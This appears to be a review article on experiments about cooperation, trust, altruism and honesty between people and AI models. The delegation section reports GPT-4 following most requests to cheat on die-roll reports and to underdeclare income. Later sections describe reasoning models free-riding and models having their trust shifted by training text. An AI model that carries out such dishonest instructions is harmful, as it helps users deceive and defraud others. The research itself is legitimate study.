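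In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) found that people cooperated no less with an AI than with a human once they could talk to their partner. The 234 participants, at two British universities, played seven repeated games against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or another person. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Participants cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds without conversation, 84% with one chat before each game, and 85% with a chat before every round. When they chatted before every round, participants cooperated about 8 percentage points less with a human than with the AI, though the gap was no longer statistically clear in the last three games.

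People's most common strategy against another person was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move, but against the AI it was to cooperate every time. GPT-5.2 almost always opened by cooperating, and when cooperation broke down, the human had usually defected first.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, while the no-chat group and the human pairs played in Birmingham. Conversations with the AI could also last longer. No human pairs played without chatting, so the experiment cannot show whether there was a penalty against the AI that conversation could remove. Anwar and Georgalos cite three 2025 studies in which people cooperated less when they knew they faced an AI.

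The machine penalty therefore seems to depend on the machine and the setting, and it is clearest in single games without conversation. In both 2026 experiments, the agents that won high cooperation were neither selfish nor always generous. The fair agents sometimes defected, and GPT-5.2's play was closest to tit-for-tat.

Language models could also affect how people treat one another if people use them to judge someone's conduct. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 43,200 fictional cases in which one person helped another or refused. All but one model generally approved of helping someone with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing. The models disagreed much more about how to treat someone with a bad reputation.

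The researchers then simulated a population that judged everyone by a single rule. On a scale from 0 to 1, cooperation reached about 0.96 under a rule that approves of refusing to help disreputable people and disapproves of helping them, but about 0.24 under a rule that disapproves of both. No people took part, and the simulation assumes that everyone adopts the same model's verdicts, so the result is only a warning about a possible effect.

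### Learning to spot manipulated images

Matthew Groh, Ziv Epstein, Obradovich, Cebrian and Rahwan published *Human Detection of Machine-Manipulated Media* in 2021. Obradovich listed both MIT and the Center as affiliations on the 2019 preprint.

The team built a program that removes objects from photographs. One neural network finds an object, such as a boat, and traces its outline. The program cuts out that area, and a second network fills the hole with a plausible background, such as open sea. During training, a third network classifies pictures as filled-in or real, and the second network is adjusted in response to make its results more convincing.

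The researchers put the program on a public website called Deep Angel. Visitors saw two photographs, one of them altered, and guessed which one had something missing. The site then revealed the answer and offered another pair. Between August 2018 and May 2019 it collected 242,216 guesses from 16,542 internet addresses. The researchers treated each address as one person.

Visitors averaged 86% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Among those who saw at least ten pairs, accuracy rose from 78% on the first to 88% on the tenth, after an average of 74 seconds' practice, and then levelled off. The images appeared in random order, so later pairs were not systematically easier. Visitors also improved on the more convincing alterations, from 75% to 83%, so they were not just learning to notice clumsy ones.

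It is less clear what they learned. The altered photographs came from a set of 440 that visitors had submitted, while the untouched ones came from a standard research collection. People may have learned to recognise the kind of photograph that visitors upload, without getting better at seeing the alteration. Groh and colleagues raise a related possibility, that participants learned which scenes something could plausibly be removed from.

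The authors suggest that withholding image and text generators from the public could leave people unprepared for fakes. In the preprint, *Human detection of machine manipulated media* (2019), they wrote that exposure might "vaccinate" people, but they changed the word to "prepare" in the published version. The experiment gives this argument limited support because visitors knew that one picture in each pair was fake and learned the answer immediately, which rarely happens when people scroll through a news feed. The authors acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of practice, feedback and knowing that something is fake.

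Later studies tested other kinds of fakes. In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*, a study Obradovich did not work on, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2022) found that people and the leading detection program were about equally accurate on videos. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), however, people rated AI-generated samples as more likely to be human-made than machine-made in every country and for every type of media tested.

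Both studies predate the image generators in use in late 2026. The 88% accuracy on Deep Angel applies to one object-removal program from 2018, so it is a poor guide to how well people can detect AI images now.

### Delegation and dishonesty

The Center's best-known recent study, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), used 13 experiments to test whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Obradovich had left the Center by then and was not an author.

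In the main test, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported the result of each, earning as many cents as the number they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to leave the reporting to a simple program. In the second, which had 801 participants, those offered the program could choose whether to use it, and about half did. The results of the two studies were very similar.

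| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Share honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six numbers | Every rule matched the roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of training examples | Chose the accurate set | About 50% |
| Set a seven-point dial between accuracy and profit | Chose "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

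Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine, while someone who writes "if the roll is one, report six" has spelled out the lie. The researchers had not expected the fall in honesty among people who wrote explicit rules, which offer much less deniability.

The definitions of honesty probably exaggerate the differences. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time, close to the observed figure. But random choice cannot explain everything, because according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent, well above the rate expected by chance.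 The main results also held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead of the categories.

In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, one set for a person and another for a language model. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for a person and those for a model. GPT-4 followed 93% of requests to cheat as much as possible, while human agents followed 42%, even though they could earn a bonus for doing what the writer wanted.

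The team repeated the test with a tax game, in which participants earned money and then declared their income. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Human agents complied with 26% of requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 with 61%. In this game, participants did intend machines to declare slightly less of their income than human agents, an average of 83% compared with 85%.

The researchers also tested adding warnings to prompts for GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. In the die-roll task, general reminders about honesty worked well only with GPT-4. The other three models mostly stopped cheating only when the user's message ended with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. A user who wants to cheat has no reason to include this safeguard. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and those in use in late 2026 may respond differently.

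Delegation can also make people more prosocial. An earlier study, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, found this effect in a game in which a group must work together to avoid a shared loss. Players who delegated in that game committed to a plan for the group's problem, whereas the main attraction of delegating in the die-roll task was the chance to lie for money.

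### How far the games predict conduct elsewhere

Participants in the die-roll task could gain at most 25 cents by lying. Köbis and colleagues point to studies in which the task predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices, and to others that link the tax game to real tax compliance. These studies are good evidence that small stakes can reveal something about honesty. But the people in them acted directly rather than delegating to a machine, so the evidence does not establish that someone who sets a dial to "maximize profit" would also tell accounting software to hide income.

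Wang and colleagues cite some evidence on cooperation from driving studies, in which human drivers denied the right of way at junctions to driverless cars more often than to other human drivers. This fits the machine penalty, though drivers may simply expect a driverless car to brake. If so, they are exploiting a dependable cooperator, as some participants did with the cooperative agents.

The direction of an effect will probably carry over to other settings better than its size. GPT-4 complied with requests for full cheating about a third less often in the tax game than in the die-roll task, but still more than twice as often as people did. Even the direction can depend on the setting. Participants in 2019 cooperated less with a silent bot once they knew it was a bot, while those in 2026 cooperated at least as much with a talking AI as with a person.

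Outside the laboratory, reputations, contracts and laws could also discourage people from cheating through a machine, especially since, as Köbis and colleagues note, delegating to software may leave more evidence than asking a colleague. But the potential gains are much larger than 25 cents. A tax-filing company could test the question more directly by randomly varying how customers instruct its software and comparing their returns with audited incomes.

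## Testing language models for trust and altruism

After leaving the Center, Obradovich worked with Tim Johnson of Willamette University in Oregon to test whether a language model would behave as if it trusted a person, and whether it would give away any resources.

People often answer differently when real money is at stake. Someone may say they would share $100 with a stranger but keep all of it when given the cash. Experimental economists therefore pay participants according to their choices. Johnson and Obradovich (2022) looked for an equivalent for a language model in *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*. They promised to buy tokens, the units in which OpenAI sold the use of its models, and made the number depend on the model's answer. This machine incentive does not change the model's code or training.

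### The trust game

In a trust game, the first player gives up a guaranteed sum, which the experimenter multiplies, and relies on the second player to return a share. Here the first player was text-davinci-003 (Davinci), then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, and the second was Johnson. The prompt told Davinci that Johnson would buy X tokens if it wrote "B", and between 0 and 3X tokens if it wrote "A". Writing "A" meant giving up a guaranteed purchase and relying on Johnson's generosity. Johnson paid for the tokens with his own money, not research funds.

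The experiment had a 2×2 design, with two tasks in two versions each. One version of each task promised real purchases and the other described them as hypothetical. One task was the trust game. In the other, an unspecified randomising device, rather than a person, would set the number of tokens between zero and 3X. A model that simply favoured gambles, or the letter A, would write A in both tasks.

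X took 110 values, from $5.30 to $16.20 in ten-cent steps, which covered the middle half of the stakes in earlier trust games with people, adjusted for inflation. At OpenAI's price of two cents per thousand tokens, these stakes would buy 265,000 to 810,000 tokens. The researchers gave Davinci each stake once in each of the four conditions, for 440 prompts. They ran the experiment twice, first typing the prompts by hand and then using a program and more uniform wording. The table shows how many times out of 110 Davinci wrote A.

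| Condition | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, promised tokens | 103 | 77 |
| Trust game, hypothetical tokens | 26 | 45 |
| Random device, promised tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Random device, hypothetical tokens | 10 | 3 |

Johnson and Obradovich had thought it reasonable to expect the opposite, that the model would profess trust when nothing depended on it and become warier when something did. A preference for risk cannot explain the result, because Davinci almost always took the certain X, even though A would pay 1.5X on average if the device picked every amount from zero to 3X equally often. The size of the stake made no detectable difference in any condition.

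One of the printed statistics is wrong. The authors compared the promised and hypothetical versions with a chi-square test, which measures how far the counts depart from what equal rates would produce. With the usual correction for small samples, the formula is

χ² = N × (|ad − bc| − N/2)² / (R₁ × R₂ × C₁ × C₂)

Here a and b are the numbers of trusting and other answers when Johnson promised tokens, and c and d are the same counts for hypothetical tokens. N is the total number of answers, and the R and C terms are the row and column totals. In the second experiment, a is 77, b is 33, c is 45 and d is 65, counting one unclear answer as not trusting. This gives 220 × (3,520 − 110)² / (110 × 110 × 122 × 98), or about 17.7.

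The preprint gives 8.49, which is the correct value for the random-device comparison in the first experiment and probably ended up in the wrong sentence. The conclusion still holds, because 17.7 fits the reported p-value of less than 0.001, whereas 8.49 would give about 0.004. The formula also reproduces the 108.25 reported for the first trust-game comparison.

### The dictator game

In January 2023 the pair posted a second preprint, in which they tested four OpenAI models for altruism using the dictator game. In this game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. The recipient cannot refuse or retaliate, so a purely selfish player gives nothing.

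The researchers first gave each model a task that involved nobody else, in which it chose its own payoff in tokens from a given range. They did this because a gift is a sacrifice only if the giver would otherwise take more for itself, and a model that wrote numbers at random would look generous by accident. Davinci chose the maximum in 92% of trials. It was the only one of the four models to do so in most trials, so only its gifts could reasonably count as sacrifices.

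Davinci was also the most generous of the four, and the researchers describe its rate of giving as similar to that between people. People give away about 28% on average, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Davinci gave substantially more to other AI models than to the human experimenter or an anonymous charity. This is weak evidence of a general preference for machines, because naming a different recipient also changes the prompt and the result comes from only one model.

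The peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, made a more cautious claim. The preprint had reported evidence of behaviour consistent with altruism in an AI agent. *Social experiments assess ‘artificial’ altruism displayed by large language models*, the Lifeboat Foundation's summary of the journal article, says that models "simulate" altruism in specific experiments. "Simulate" fits the evidence better, because a model can produce the text an altruist would write without having any wish to help.

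### Does a promise of tokens work as an incentive?

The purchases gave davinci nothing it could use, since the money went to OpenAI. They also could not have affected its answers, because Johnson could buy the tokens only after the model had responded. For the model, the "real" and "hypothetical" prompts therefore differed only in their wording.

People in experiments also respond to a promise, since they usually choose before they are paid. But they can use the money and have reasons to believe the experimenter. Davinci may just have learned from its training text that promises of payment and hypothetical questions tend to get different replies. The experiments cannot show whether it was doing this or responding to the incentive itself.

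Johnson and Obradovich say they are studying "trust-like behavior", not whether the model has a concept of trust. This follows the machine behaviour approach and suits one of the uses they propose, which is repeating the test on new models to see how their behaviour changes. It fits less well with their reason for offering incentives, which was that a model might otherwise answer falsely about its trust in people. A model can misreport its trust only if it has some underlying attitude to report.

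The number of trials also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 110 prompts in each condition were nearly identical, and all went to one model. The small p-values are evidence that the difference held across the stakes, but not that it would hold with other wording or other models. Between the two experiments, the promised-token version of the trust game, as printed, lost only its opening word, "Currently", and the researchers switched from manual to automatic querying. Trusting answers fell from 103 to 77. That drop of 26 is not much less than the gap of 32 between promised and hypothetical tokens in the second experiment.

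Later work found little evidence that promising models payment improves their performance. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and copying distorted text. Average accuracy was 68.1% when the prompt ruled out payment and 68.6% when it promised 50 cents per correct answer. A promise of payment could still affect a model's choice between keeping money and trusting someone with it, because that choice, unlike these tasks, has no right answer.

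Researchers have not settled on a standard way to run these tests. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed 12 published studies and found that four described a hypothetical payment scheme to the model, six did not, and two did so only for some tasks. In their own experiments, replacing open-ended answers with multiple choice significantly changed models' decisions in about half the games. The trust game given to Davinci allowed only two answers, and the researchers who ran it suggested that future versions let the model send part of the sum.

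### Generosity depends on the test

Researchers at the Center also studied these games without Obradovich. In *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to advise players instead of playing itself. The person taking the advice gets the payoff, so it doesn't matter that a model has no obvious use for money. The researchers found that the advice was sensitive to reciprocity but not to strategic risk.

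Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared what 24 models said about their own altruism with what they chose. Each model rated itself on 15 statements, then made 17 forced choices between helping oneself and helping others, with each choice presented three times. The average self-rating was equivalent to 77.5% of the maximum, but the models picked the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Andric calls the difference a "virtue signaling gap".

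The two percentages are not really comparable. The first is an average self-rating of 5.65 on a seven-point scale, converted to run from 0 to 100, which is not a prediction of how many of the 17 choices will be altruistic. The choices were also about what a friend should do, as Andric acknowledges, so they measured advice. In one, the friend could swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and waiting counted as selfish even though it might be sensible. The study is more useful for comparing models, whose altruism scores ranged from 48% to 85% on the same questions.

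Even those comparisons may not carry over to other games. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. People usually offer 40–50%. The models' average offers ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for the small Llama 3.2. Yet in Andric's test, GPT-5 mini had made the altruistic choice 73% of the time, an above-average rate.

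The same model's offers could also vary greatly with its role. Araujo and Uhlig estimated that the larger Llama 3.3 offered about 92% of a $10 sum when it played for itself against another AI, but about 20% when it advised a person. As a responder, it would have accepted 10% on average, far less than the 92% it offered.

A large offer in this game is not necessarily altruistic, because it also makes rejection less likely. Many of the models' written explanations included that reason, but Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations do not reliably show how a model reached its answer. They suspect that training models to be helpful and polite made some of them too generous, but they did not test this by comparing models before and after that training.

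They also found that four of the six models offered a smaller share as the sum rose from $10 to $10,000. Davinci's trust had not varied with the stakes, but its largest stake was only about three times its smallest, so a wider range might have shown an effect.

The dictator game has produced similarly uneven results. The preprint *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2024; later published as Ma, 2026) reported that models' behaviour varied substantially with their design and the wording of the prompt, in no clear pattern.

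### Reasoning models and cooperation

Davinci answered without first reasoning in writing. Many newer models do reason before they reply, and Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that this can make models less cooperative. They compared models from four companies with and without reasoning, running each game 100 times per model. In one, a public goods game, four players each choose whether to contribute to a common pot. The pot is doubled and split equally, so players get back only 50 cents of each dollar they contribute, but the group does best if everyone contributes.

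The table shows the results without and then with reasoning.

| Models compared | Share given in dictator game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Contribution in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

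Reasoning lowered every figure, but by very different amounts. Claude still cooperated almost every time, while DeepSeek's model rarely did so even without reasoning. The paired models can also differ in ways other than reasoning. For example, o1 is a separate model from GPT-4o. But the drop also appeared within a single model. When the researchers made GPT-4o work through 15 steps before choosing, its contribution rate in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%.

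In ten-round games, all-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, but the group as a whole earned less. Li and Shirado did not tell the models how many rounds they would play, so o1 was not simply defecting because the game was about to end.

In a larger study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's provider explained more of the variation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Reasoning seemed to make little difference within the same model. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without its thinking mode and 26.5% with it, and the versions of Claude Haiku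 4.5 with and without reasoning were within a percentage point of each other.

The two extremes, GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6, are not strictly comparable because they faced different opponents. GPT-5 Nano was in a group of 16 models that played one another as well as fixed strategies, such as always defecting. Claude Opus 4.6 played only fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination. Its overall cooperation rate depended heavily on its opponents, since it cooperated in 93% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in under 5% after a defection. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated, whatever the other player had done. The gap between them is therefore real, but a different set of opponents could change its size.

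A company's newer models can also cooperate more or less than its older ones. Cooperation by OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations. These shifts support Johnson and Obradovich's case for repeating such tests on each new model, even if one doubts their token incentive.

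### Changing trust and giving from within

Two studies from October 2026 changed the model itself as well as recording its choices. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about how people use AI. The documents for each copy covered the same 1,625 scenarios, but one set portrayed users mainly as helping others and another as exploiting them. The researchers then had the models play a simulated trust game in which each model could send any part of $10.

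Like the Davinci experiments, this study compared a person with a random device. The researchers showed the models a record of ten past exchanges in which the other side had returned very little. Models that had read about exploitative users sent an average of $0.08 when a person controlled the return and $7.19 when a device with the same record did. Models that had read about helpful users sent $4.30 to the person and $5.40 to the device. The bad record therefore counted against a person much more when the model had learned to expect bad motives.

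Because the researchers controlled the training text, this is stronger evidence than the Davinci result that a model's choices can depend on what it has learned about people. It does not establish that the model feels distrust. The model's choices also did not always match its stated expectations. After ten generous exchanges with a user of AI assistants, the two kinds of model expected similar returns, but the distrustful ones sent $3.70 and the others about $8.60. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the tests on a second model, OLMo, distrustful copies again sent more to the device than to a person, but no more to the device than the trusting copies did.

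Zhang and colleagues looked for the internal activity behind giving in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They gave it two dictator-game prompts that differed in one word, telling it to be either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. On average, it gave away 49.1% with the "generous" prompt and 22.1% with the "selfish" one. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, to find 2,048 features that consistently differed between the two prompts.

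To test whether these features affected giving, they first copied values from one condition into the other. Under the generous prompt, replacing one group of features with their "selfish" values cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for a random group of the same size. These influential features were more active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning than in quick judgements. They then combined the useful features into a steering vector, f, and added it to the activity h in each layer they targeted as the model answered a neutral prompt:

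h′ = h + αf

A positive α pushes the model towards the generous pattern and a negative one towards the selfish pattern. The vector came from the dictator game, but it also changed how much the model invested in the trust game. The model normally invested 16.4% of its money, but it invested 43.2% when α was 1 and 2.8% when α was −1. The same vector barely changed the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it was not just making the model write larger or smaller numbers.

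The features may still represent something narrower than altruism, such as how to play a generous person, since the researchers found them by assigning the model that role. Zhang and colleagues found a way to raise or lower the amounts the model handed over in both games, but a single level of generosity would not explain how it behaved without steering. With no role assigned, it gave away 46.4% in the dictator game, where it could get nothing back, but invested only 16.4% in the trust game, where the other player could return some of the money.
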